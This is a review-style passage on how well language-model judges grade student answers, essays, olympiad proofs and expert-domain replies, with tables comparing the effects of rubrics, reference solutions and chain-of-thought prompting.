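Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, nearly supply the missing comparison, though with a weaker model. They had the open model Mixtral-8x7B mark 100 answers to each of 12 middle-school science questions, and deliberately left CoT out of the scoring prompts. Giving Mixtral an analytic rubric written by human experts raised its accuracy from 34.83%, roughly what guessing would achieve on a three-level question, to 50.41%. This 15.6-point gain is slightly larger than the one Lee and colleagues obtained from CoT, question and rubric together. The models and questions differ, so one gain can't be subtracted from the other, but a rubric alone can clearly produce an improvement of this size.

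Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether Mixtral would grade by the same criteria as a human. They asked it to write its own analytic rubric for each question and measured the overlap with the human rubric by an F1 score, which combines the share of Mixtral's rules that match a human rule with the share of human rules that Mixtral's rubric includes. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Mixtral then marked the answers with each rubric.

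| Rubric in the scoring prompt | Match with human rubric (F1) | Scoring accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 34.83 |
| Human experts' | 1.000 | 50.41 |
| Mixtral's, after one sample rubric from another question | 0.580 | 49.17 |
| Mixtral's, after sample rubrics from the 11 other questions | 0.664 | 49.41 |
| The same, plus the question's holistic rubric | 0.752 | 54.58 |
| The same 11 samples, plus graded student answers | 0.350 | 48.41 |

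Showing Mixtral graded answers made its rubrics much less like the human ones. Wu and colleagues found that the rules it wrote after reading these answers were often lists of topics. For a question on heating water, one rule required an answer to show the kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating, but did not require it to state that heating increases this energy. An answer could therefore satisfy the rule while getting the physics wrong.

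Yet Mixtral marked almost as accurately with these keyword rubrics as with the human ones. The keyword rubrics raised its accuracy by 13.6 points and the human rubrics by 15.6, so most of the improvement came from having any rubric at all. Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between rubric quality and scoring accuracy, but it covers only six settings. Four of these are within two points of each other in accuracy, while accuracy typically varied by about ten points from question to question.

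Wu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut works so well because students who mention the key terms have usually got the logic right too. On an ordinary set of answers, a judge that counts terms will therefore agree with human scorers nearly as often as one that checks the logic. Only answers like the dough example would show the difference, and they are rare until students learn what earns marks.

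The keyword rules are weaker evidence about how Mixtral scores without a rubric, because it wrote rubrics and marked answers in separate tasks. The rules show what Mixtral extracts from graded answers when asked for a rubric, but the standard a model describes may be better or worse than the one it applies. Wu and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would put the graded answers in the scoring prompt, add correct terms to wrong answers, and check whether the marks rise.

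Their matching method can also reject a sound rule. The human rubric for one question includes the rule that air particles inside a ball move faster when the ball warms. Mixtral wrote that the particles move more slowly when the ball cools, and the automatic comparison counted this as a mismatch. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules are scientifically equivalent, but add that a student who can explain the cold case may not understand the warm one.

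### Reasoning by human scorers

Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses*, because every prompt in their experiment contained the rubric. GPT-4 marked answers from a middle-school unit on rainwater. The students were shown a fictitious classmate's diagram, which used arrows of different sizes for rainfall, absorption and runoff. They explained what the sizes meant and identified two correct features of the diagram and two mistakes.

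Cohn and colleagues put four or five student answers in the prompt, either with scores alone or with scores and a human scorer's reasoning. The reasoning always quoted the student, cited the rubric and then stated the score. The table shows agreement between GPT-4 and the human scorers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| Question | No examples | Scores only | Scores with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
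| Meaning of the arrow sizes | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Two strengths, total score | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Two mistakes, total score | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The reasoning improved agreement on one question and reduced it on the other two. GPT-4 also gave nine separate marks for particular ideas, and agreement rose on five and fell on four. Each test set had at most 54 answers, so small differences mean little. The drop from 1.00 to 0.89 on the first question comes from about two answers. The improvement on the second is harder to dismiss, because the share of exactly correct totals rose from 53% to 75%. But part of that improvement only recovered agreement lost by using examples with scores but no reasoning, which had done worse than using no examples.

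The question that benefited was also the hardest for the human scorers, who needed three rounds of discussion to agree on how to mark it. They deliberately included answers they had disagreed on as examples in the prompt, so the reasoning in those examples showed GPT-4 how they had settled cases that the rubric left open. The examples therefore gave GPT-4 both information about the marking standard and a pattern of reasoning to imitate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. One could separate them by adding the same rulings to the rubric and asking for the score alone.

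Cohn and colleagues then searched GPT-4's mistakes on other answers for recurring errors and added corrected examples to the prompt. Agreement rose to 0.95, 0.87 and 0.90 on the three questions. The new prompts contained about two to three times as many examples, so the corrections may not explain all of the improvement. One attempted correction caused new errors. GPT-4 kept awarding a point to students who praised the size of the absorption arrow, even though that size is wrong in the diagram. When the researchers added reasoning to stop this, GPT-4 began to mismark answers it had previously got right.

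The most useful finding on heuristic bias comes from their review of the remaining errors. When the example reasoning became too detailed, GPT-4 sometimes treated the word "because" as proof that a student had given a scientific reason. It credited the phrase "arrow size" even when the student had not connected it to the science, and it failed to recognise "run off" as "runoff". Detailed reasoning in a prompt can therefore create a keyword bias by drawing a model's attention to particular words.

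### Essays

Essays offer less for a judge to check, and the gains from reasoning before scoring are correspondingly small. Stahl and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, mark school essays from ASAP, a collection of nearly 13,000 essays on eight tasks. They asked for the score alone or with either an explanation or feedback for the student, placed before or after the score. The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa between the model's scores and the human scores for prompts without examples.

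| Requested output | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Score only | 0.529 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.513 |
| Explanation, then score | 0.533 |
| Score, then feedback | 0.517 |
| Feedback, then score | 0.527 |
| Step-by-step analysis and feedback, then score | 0.533 |

Putting the reasons before the score was better than putting them after it, by 0.020 for explanations and 0.010 for feedback, as one would expect if written reasons influence the score. But the best reasons-first prompts gained only 0.004 over asking for the score alone. Explaining first improved agreement on six of the eight essay tasks and lowered it on the other two, by up to 0.054.

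The score-only prompt gave Mistral-7B just the range of possible marks, while the prompts that asked for explanations or feedback contained the full rubric. Adding the rubric and reasoning together therefore barely improved the scoring here, in contrast to the large gains on science answers. Mistral-7B may have been too weak to apply either. Essay rubrics also use vaguer phrases, such as "a partial or literal understanding of the text", which give a judge less to look for than a list of required facts.

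Adding one example essay with its score and a human scorer's justification helped more, raising agreement from 0.517 to 0.540 when the model gave the score before the feedback. That feedback could not have affected the score, so the gain must have come from the information in the example. Adding more examples brought no further improvement (0.538).

A smaller essay study can't measure the effect of CoT because it had no comparison prompt without it. In *Investigating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Reflective Assessment Methods*, Masikisiki, Marivate and Hlophe (2023) tested chatbots on 17 reflective essays by third-year medical students, using two prompts that they both describe as CoT. One explained the scoring levels, and the other also included sample essays. ChatGPT's kappa was 0.14 with the first and 0.53 with the second, which at most suggests that the sample essays helped.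 With only 17 essays, a few different marks can change kappa substantially. The results also include a correlation of 1.59 for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

Masikisiki and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT tended to mark more strictly than people did. When the human markers read its justifications, they changed their scores to match, and the researchers took this as confirmation that ChatGPT had been right. It may have been, but a persuasive justification for a wrong score could have had the same effect. Human scores are a useful standard only if the markers settle on them before they see the model's reasons.

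### What 890 results leave out

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a meta-analysis, does not show whether reasoning helps in grading short answers, because it did not record whether a model wrote reasons before the score. It combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked answers to the same ten school questions, all from a competition held over a decade ago. The analysis related agreement with human scorers to the model's type, size and vocabulary, the subject of the question, and how well human scorers agreed with each other.

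Models agreed less well with people on reading questions than on science questions. Wu and colleagues found that the right terms in a science answer often go with the right idea. A reading answer, however, can express an interpretation in many ways. If reasoning before scoring makes a model attend to meaning, it should help most on reading questions. Comparing direct and reasons-first scoring on these ten questions would be a good test of this.

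Hardy also found lower agreement for GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, than for models with an encoder, which read an answer in both directions. A pure encoder such as BERT returns a label and can't write reasons. The strongest systems on these questions are groups of models trained separately for each question. A system can therefore mark well without written reasoning if it has learned the standard from enough marked answers. Hardy suggests that GPT-style models may be prone to inventing justifications with no basis in the rubric, but didn't test this explanation.

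Hardy estimates the difference at 0.37 but warns that only the direction of the estimates is reliable. The figure is on a transformed scale, where equal steps do not correspond to equal steps in kappa. For an encoder model with a kappa of 0.78, the estimate would imply a kappa of about 0.58 for a comparable GPT-style model.

Another limit is that the models tested are old. Hardy reports that the best results from prompting alone, with GPT-4 or GPT-4.1, were well below the 2012 baseline. Neither is a reasoning model, and both are far behind current models. Hardy also found that most other papers on this dataset omit either the standard agreement measure or some of the ten questions, and suspects that they leave out poor results. If so, these older models performed even worse than the published results indicate.

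Hardy found that how well people agreed on a question did not predict how well the models scored it. Some questions that human scorers marked very consistently were among the hardest for the models. Cohn and colleagues had the opposite impression from their three questions, because GPT-4 struggled most with the one that had divided the human scorers. Hardy's result is stronger evidence because it covers ten questions and many models, so schools shouldn't assume that a model can safely mark the questions people mark consistently.

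### Weak language as a surface cue

In a subject such as physics, a student may understand an idea but express it badly, as in this invented answer: "In space is nothing so no sound, but helmets touch and then it goes through." If the rubric covers only physics, a lower mark for the clumsy wording reflects heuristic bias.

Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, looked for this bias in 116 explanations by Year 9 students in Hamburg. The students explained why one astronaut can't hear another shout in space but hears him faintly when their helmets touch. An expert scored the physics from 0 to 2 and, separately, the vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling and punctuation. A second expert scored about a third of the explanations and agreed closely with the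 first on both scales.

Feser and Tschisgale then compared the expert's physics scores with those of nine trained classifiers and two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. The language models received the experts' scoring scheme and scored every explanation ten times. The table shows their results in percent.

| Score compared with the expert's | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | 23.0 | 15.0 |
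| The same | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Too high | 4.5 | 10.6 |

These percentages combine well-written and poorly written explanations, so they measure how strict each model was, not how much language mattered. To isolate the role of language, Feser and Tschisgale compared explanations that experts had given the same physics score. This was necessary because an explanation with full marks can only be underrated and one with zero can only be overrated. All 11 scoring systems underrated explanations more often when the language was weaker. Each one-point drop on the language scale multiplied the odds of underrating by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the system, and the effect was statistically significant for five of the 11. Strong language did not consistently lead to overrating.

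The consistent direction of the results is persuasive, but the researchers did not alter the language themselves. Vague wording can also leave doubt about whether a student understands the physics, so a cautious judge might reasonably withhold a mark. Earlier studies found the same tendency in science teachers. Other evidence on language models is mixed. Feser and Tschisgale cite one study in which the models gave language more weight than human raters did, and another that found no difference in scoring accuracy between texts by native and non-native speakers.

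The experiment did not vary the reasoning within any one model. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and ran at medium effort, while GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. GPT-5-mini gave fewer scores that were too low and more that were too high, and its overall agreement was only two points better. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute any of these differences to reasoning.

Reasoning could make a judge either more or less likely to penalise correct physics that is clumsily worded. A judge that restates the explanation in clear terms before scoring it may notice that the physics is right, while one that goes through it phrase by phrase may list the imprecise words and mark it down. Feser and Tschisgale recommend experiments that change the language and keep the physics constant. Scoring such explanations with one model at several levels of reasoning effort would show which effect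 is stronger.

A label can be a cue in student grading too. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade pupil's essay twice, changing only whether the prompt described the writer as "White" or "Black". ChatGPT awarded 1 point out of 2 with the "White" label and 0 with the "Black" label, and described the same spelling and grammar errors as "several" in one response and "numerous" in the other. A single pair of responses is not enough to distinguish bias from random error, but schools could easily repeat the test many times, with and without chain-of-thought reasoning.

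### Stable scores and shared mistakes

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models mark 996 science answers from a public dataset, three times each. The models were versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen (which the paper calls Qianwen). Each scored answers on five set criteria, such as whether an answer includes the right concepts and whether it relates them correctly. Zhao and Li did not vary the models' reasoning or include a condition in which a model gave only an overall mark, so their results show how well the models score under this setup but can't show what reasoning or the criteria contribute.

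The judges did much better than keyword counting. Their AUC, here the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, was 0.909 for GPT, 0.900 for DeepSeek and 0.872 for Qwen. Word overlap with the reference answer had an AUC of 0.741, and length alone had 0.585. Keywords are therefore somewhat informative about correctness, which makes them a tempting shortcut, but the models did not rely on them entirely. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models gave correct answers an average of 3.1 and answers that contradicted the reference an average of 1.3.

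The models' scores were also very stable. When Zhao and Li averaged three runs, every model reached at least 0.977 on a standard reliability measure, where 1 means that repeated runs separate the answers perfectly. Individual marks varied more than this suggests: GPT gave exactly the same average mark in two runs only 36% of the time, although the typical difference was 0.24 points.

Stability did not prevent errors. Zhao and Li counted an answer as correct if its average score was at least 3, and compared the result with the official label. GPT was wrong on 154 answers, DeepSeek on 159 and Qwen on 169. All three were wrong on the same 89 answers, compared with about four expected if their errors had been independent.

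Some of these 89 answers may be borderline, and some official labels may be mistaken. Combining the models did not help. The average of all nine scores was wrong on 156 answers, two more than GPT alone. Averaging cannot remove the errors that all three models shared, which were more than half of each model's total.

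## Does it help in grading mathematical proofs?

Prompting a language model to reason before it grades a proof has not reliably brought its marks closer to experts' marks. A marking scheme written for the specific problem helps much more, and a correct solution to compare against usually helps somewhat. Even with both, many models give incomplete proofs too much credit.

Proofs are a hard test because a proof can look complete but fail at a single step. Suppose an exam asks students to prove that the product of any four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24. One student writes: "One of the numbers is divisible by 4, one by 3 and one by 2. Since 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, the product is divisible by 24." The statement is true and the proof looks complete, but the number divisible by 2 may be the same one that is divisible by 4. The same argument would apply to 3, 4 and 5, whose product, 60, is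 not divisible by 24. A correct proof notes that two of the four numbers are even and one of these is divisible by 4, so their product is divisible by 8.

The judge has to find this flaw, which requires mathematical understanding, and then decide how many marks to deduct. The deduction depends on the marking scheme, which might treat the flaw as a small gap or as a failure to prove the only difficult part.

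### Misled by the answer under review

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran an early test using maths questions with a final answer, not proofs. GPT-4 compared two weak chatbots' answers to ten questions, judging each pair in both orders, which made 20 comparisons. With the default prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of them. A chain-of-thought prompt that told it to solve the problem itself before grading reduced this to 6. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and the researchers put its solution into the grading prompt as a reference answer.

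In a tiny sample, GPT-4 sometimes misgraded answers to problems that it could solve when asked separately. Under the CoT prompt, its own working often contained exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading.

One of the benchmark's questions asks for f(2), where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The correct answer is 0. Suppose a chatbot works out 4 × 2³ as 24 instead of 32 and arrives at −8. When the judge starts its own solution, the line "4 × 2³ = 24" is already in its input, so the judge is more likely to repeat it. Having the judge solve the problem in a separate call keeps the mistake out of its input.

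A separate solution helps only if it is correct. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that a judge's ability to answer a question significantly affected how well it graded other answers to it. The researchers also had to correct some reference answers in MT-Bench, the benchmark Zheng and colleagues introduced.

A judge can compare its own final number with a student's, but two valid proofs of the same statement may have almost nothing in common. The grading prompt in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) therefore states twice that a student's answer does not have to match the sample solution.

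### Free reasoning, fixed steps and comparison

*Rethinking LLM Judges* provides the most direct test of CoT on competition mathematics. It compares grading prompts across five models, using two sets of human-graded solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. The first uses problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, and the second is at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

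Letting the judge reason freely often made its scores less consistent and had no significant effect on its agreement with human graders. Structured CoT, which constrains how the judge reasons, often improved agreement over scoring without CoT, most clearly for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. More elaborate procedures, including G-Eval and a debate between models, did worse than simpler ones.

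The most reliable method was comparative prompting, in which the judge is instructed in a single prompt to compare the student's solution explicitly with a reference answer. Its correlation with human grades ranked in the top three on all five models and first on three. This is weak evidence that reasoning itself helps, because the reference answer also gives the judge information about the problem.

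*Mixture of Graders* tested 13 grading strategies on the same two benchmarks, and comparative prompting was again the best on average. On 76% of individual problems, however, a different strategy did best. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because if all 13 strategies were equally good and chance decided the best one for each problem, it would differ from any given strategy 92% of the time.

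Better evidence that different problems suit different strategies comes from a small model trained to choose a strategy based only on the problem and the reference answer. It beat the best fixed strategy for every open-weight judge on the Putnam set, reducing squared error by up to 27.8%.

Most other recent studies of proof grading let every judge reason. They measure how well reasoning judges grade and what helps them, but not how the same judges would do without reasoning.

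### Too much credit for unfinished proofs

In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its maximum thinking budget and asked it to analyse each proof step by step, find all the errors and then give a mark from 0 to 7. They used two sets of model-written solutions that humans had graded. One had 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems. The other was drawn from 385 solutions to 2025 olympiad problems on MathArena, a platform that tests models on new competitions. They left out most of the MathArena solutions that scored zero, to balance the grades.

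The judge recognised complete proofs well but marked weak and partly correct ones too generously. It almost never gave less than 3. On the MathArena set, its marks correlated with the human marks at 0.67 but differed from them by 2.32 points on average. Giving every solution the average human mark would have produced a smaller error, 1.87 points.

Mahdavi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of measuring partial progress. To judge how far an unfinished proof has got, a grader has to know where its approach leads, and being able to solve the problem another way is not enough.

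They therefore collected many correct solutions to each problem and had the model pick the group most similar to the proof under review. In the fuller versions, the model also broke the reference solution into its main ideas and divided the seven points among them before grading. The table shows the weighted kappa between the model's marks and human marks, and the average error in points.

| Grader | MathArena, kappa | MathArena, error | Shortlist, kappa | Shortlist, error |
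| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step analysis only | 0.36 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 1.76 |
| With a similar reference solution | 0.42 | 2.27 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| With reference and rubric | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| With reference and rubric based on milestones | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 1.20 |

The reference solution alone helped a little, and the rubric accounted for most of the improvement. The fuller versions also used more model calls, but the extra computation probably doesn't explain the improvement, since running the step-by-step grader several times and averaging its marks produced no consistent gain.

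*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the two kinds of help more clearly. Experts graded 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. Six judges then graded the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how many points too high (+) or too low (−) each judge's marks were on average.

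| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, every judge was too generous, including the five reasoning models. Providing the marking scheme removed most of the excess. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised every judge's marks again and increased the average error for all of them except o3. Ma and colleagues recommend including a marking scheme by default, and their results support adding the reference solution only for o3.

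The grading scheme improves a judge's agreement with the experts partly because the experts used the same scheme. When o3 received a different scheme for the same problems, it agreed with them less. The test is fair if a judge's job is to apply a given standard, but it doesn't show that the judge could recognise partial progress without one.

Whether a grader's generosity matters depends on how its marks are used. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs, compared graders using a measure that ignores any constant shift in marks. Its training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so adding a point to each changes nothing. However, the excess marks that Mahdavi and colleagues found went mostly to weaker solutions. This narrows the gap between a worthless attempt and a partly successful one, which is the difference such training needs to reward.

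### Impressive proofs with false claims

Ma and colleagues built their best grader, ProofGrader, by combining five runs of o3, each given the reference solution and marking scheme. They read 50 solutions on which at least two of the runs differed from the experts' mark by two points or more. ProofGrader tended to award too many marks when a proof mirrored the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, even if its central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors as minor gaps. When it marked too low, it had often counted one flaw twice or penalised missing justification for trivial steps.

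With a detailed rubric, a strong reasoning model still gave credit for how a proof looked, which is a heuristic bias. This evidence comes from reading the model's errors, not from a controlled test.

Adding reasoning steps did not consistently make grading more accurate. Ma and colleagues tried a two-stage procedure in which the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then gave a mark. The average error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points for o4-mini and from 1.36 to 1.30 for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3.

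*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, made by planting errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Most of the errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. The test is harder because much of the text can still read like a correct proof, so a grader that relies on surface plausibility may miss the errors.

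With the reference solution and marking scheme, no model reached a kappa of 0.70 in ordinary grading. Without them, the best kappa was 0.53. Some small models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the extra material, because they often invented details and failed to follow the reference solution.

The next table shows four of the models with full information. A positive bias means marks that were too high.

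| Model | One run: kappa | One run: bias | Majority of 16: kappa | Majority of 16: bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.64 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.45 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.30 | +1.81 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.28 | +2.15 |

Three of the four models were too generous by more than a point, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict. Voting over 16 runs hardly changed the bias, perhaps partly because the low sampling temperature made the runs similar.

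Ospanov and colleagues had more success when they made the model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair these justified grades were, rating the promising ones more often. Gemini's kappa rose to 0.63 and its bias fell to +0.34. Qwen's kappa rose to 0.57, but it went from grading too generously to too strictly (a bias of −0.98). In an ordinary run, a model that starts by praising a proof may never make the case for a low mark, but this method requires it to. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme.

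With 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little. The models date from late 2025 to spring 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### Small changes in rubric wording

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena's current methods, reports much closer agreement between judges and people. Three models graded solutions to the six 2026 USAMO problems, and the MathArena team then reviewed every solution by hand. The table gives three of the solvers' total scores as percentages of full marks.

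| Solutions written by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

GPT-5.4's totals were almost identical to the reviewed ones. The other two judges overrated the weaker sets of solutions by up to 19 points. This fits the earlier finding that judges give too much credit for incomplete proofs, and near-perfect solutions leave little room for overrating. A preference for their own solutions doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini overrated Claude's more than its own.

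To counter this generosity, MathArena used the lowest of the three marks when the judges roughly agreed. When they didn't, each judge read all three assessments and graded again, and MathArena then took the lowest mark. The resulting totals were within one percentage point of the reviewed totals for all three solvers.

Several features of the procedure may have contributed to this agreement. The judges could run code to check calculations, and a model had rewritten the proofs in a standard format. The reviewers read the judges' explanations while checking the marks, which may have drawn them towards the same verdicts. For the two geometry problems, the reviewers assumed that the judges had collectively found every error. Agreement with independent human graders might have been lower.

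The MathArena team found that the rubric mattered more than they had expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics from several reference solutions, but some drafts were so rigid that they excluded minor variations of valid approaches. The team substantially rewrote most of the drafts. Even so, small phrasing problems often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks.

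In the divisibility example, a rubric might award two points for "showing that the product is divisible by 8". A judge that reads this literally could give both points to a student who merely states that the product is divisible by 8. The wording "proving that the two even numbers contribute a factor of 8" would be less ambiguous. The judge cannot work out which of the two the examiner meant by reasoning about the student's proof.

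General instructions about strictness also affect the marks. When Ma and colleagues told three judge models to follow the marking scheme literally instead of allowing equivalent approaches, each model's marks fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. This made o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose marks had been too high, more accurate, but it made o3 less accurate.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Its first prompt was too strict on seven discrete mathematics questions, and a version that gave partial credit more liberally reduced the average error for every model family. How generously a model grades therefore depends partly on the prompt. The strict prompt still produced the highest correlation with the instructor's total scores, so the prompt that best reproduces the ranking of students may not give them the right marks.

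Disagreements over student work are also often about the grading standard. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) told four judges, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to analyse a student's steps against the rubric before scoring. It sorted their large disagreements with human graders into four groups: the severity of errors, the norms for presenting the working, logical rigour and the recognition of insight. A judge can understand every line of a proof and still disagree with a human grader about any of these.

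### Solving a problem and grading a solution

Leading models can now solve many of the problems that judges struggled to grade. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, while the best model available before the 2025 competition scored below 5% on that year's problems. Weak mathematical ability is therefore a less convincing general explanation for grading errors than it was in 2023.

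Solving ability still helps. Of MathArena's three judge models, GPT-5.4 was both the best solver and the best judge. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more problems than Claude Opus 4.6 and was the less accurate judge, overrating both its own solutions and Claude's by more than Claude did. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that ranking models by how well they solve problems doesn't reliably rank them as judges.

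One reason may be that a judge starts from a text presented as correct. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a related test, BrokenArXiv, in which models are asked to prove a false statement based on a recent research paper. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or replies that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Accepting a false premise is a different error from accepting a false step in someone else's proof, but a model prone to the first may also be prone to the second, even if it solves problems well itself.

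## What happens in medicine, mental health, law and engineering?

In specialised fields, LLM judges agree with experts on some questions and differ widely from them on others. Studies comparing judges with experts usually test a single prompt, so they show more about where judges fail than about whether reasoning before scoring would help. In the largest medical experiment to vary the reasoning, a CoT prompt made most models less accurate, but the tasks mostly involved reading patient records, not scoring.

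### What reasoning can and cannot add

Suppose a patient with advanced kidney disease asks a chatbot for healthy snacks, and it suggests bananas, dried apricots and nuts. All three are rich in potassium, which can build up to dangerous levels when the kidneys fail. A language model scoring this answer might write: "The answer is specific, favours whole foods and avoids added sugar. Score: 5." All of that reasoning is true, but a dietitian might score the answer 1 because of the potassium.

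A field is specialised for a judge model to the extent that correct scores depend on facts the model may lack, errors that only an expert would look for, and professional standards missing from the prompt. For example, the model may lack the information that potassium is dangerous for this patient. It may have that information but not use it, because the answer looks fine to anyone who isn't checking for potassium. Or it may detect the potassium but have no information on how heavily dietitians penalise such a mistake, because the prompt doesn't include it.

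Reasoning can help a model judge use knowledge it already has. If the judge lists the patient's conditions before scoring, having "kidney disease" in its recent output may make it more likely to consider potassium. But the judge's reasoning draws only on the prompt and its training. If neither contains the clinic's rule for marking unsafe advice, the judge can only guess at the rule. The guess may read as smoothly as a real standard, and the judge then bases its score on it. A rubric can supply the rule directly, as it did in the Safety comparisons where rubrics beat thinking.

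### Dietitians and clinical psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of model answers in their own fields, using 25 prompts per field. A GPT-4 judge compared the same pairs, but it chose an answer before explaining its choice, so no CoT preceded the verdict.

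The experts and the judge chose the better answer overall and compared the answers on specific aspects. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the experts when it was given an ordinary prompt and when the prompt gave it an expert persona.

| Question | Mental health, ordinary | Mental health, persona | Dietetics, ordinary | Dietetics, persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer overall | 60% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
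| Clarity | 70% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 56% | 67% |
| Professional standards | 64% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Educational context | 60% | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Personalisation | 67% | 67% | 56% | 44% |

The experts agreed with one another on the better answer 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, compared with 64% and 60% for GPT-4 as the judge. A judge could agree with the experts more often than they agree with one another. If each expert independently has probability p of picking the answer that the profession as a whole would prefer, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.75 when p is about 0.85, and 0.72 when p is about 0.83. A judge that always made the profession's choice would therefore agree with individual experts about 85% of the time in dietetics and 83% in mental health. The calculation is crude because it treats every pair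 of answers as equally hard, but it suggests that GPT-4 was further behind than the raw figures imply.

The persona raised overall agreement by four percentage points in each field, which is one prompt out of 25. Across the ten results for specific aspects, it raised agreement in four, lowered it in three and left three unchanged. Most of these percentages seem to be based on nine to eleven comparisons, so even the fall from 70% to 40% on clarity may be partly noise. A persona gives the judge no new facts or rules, which may be why it had no consistent effect.

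On accuracy, the judge agreed with the psychologists much more often than with the dietitians, but on professional standards the reverse was true. This pattern is tentative because there were so few comparisons, but it gives little support for assuming that a judge that is reliable on one aspect in one field will be reliable on it in others.

### Replies to people in distress

A much larger comparison, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,000 conversations with people seeking mental-health support. Each conversation has one human reply and nine replies by different models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. The resulting dataset, MentalAlign-70k, has 70,000 ratings from each judge.

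The main measure was an intraclass correlation, a statistic for how well raters agree. Badawi and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the nine models over all the conversations, then measured how closely each judge's averages followed the experts'. The version in the table ignores any constant difference between judge and experts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The last column shows how much higher the four judges' ratings were than the experts', on average.

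| Attribute | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Excess (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Informativeness | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Empathy | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
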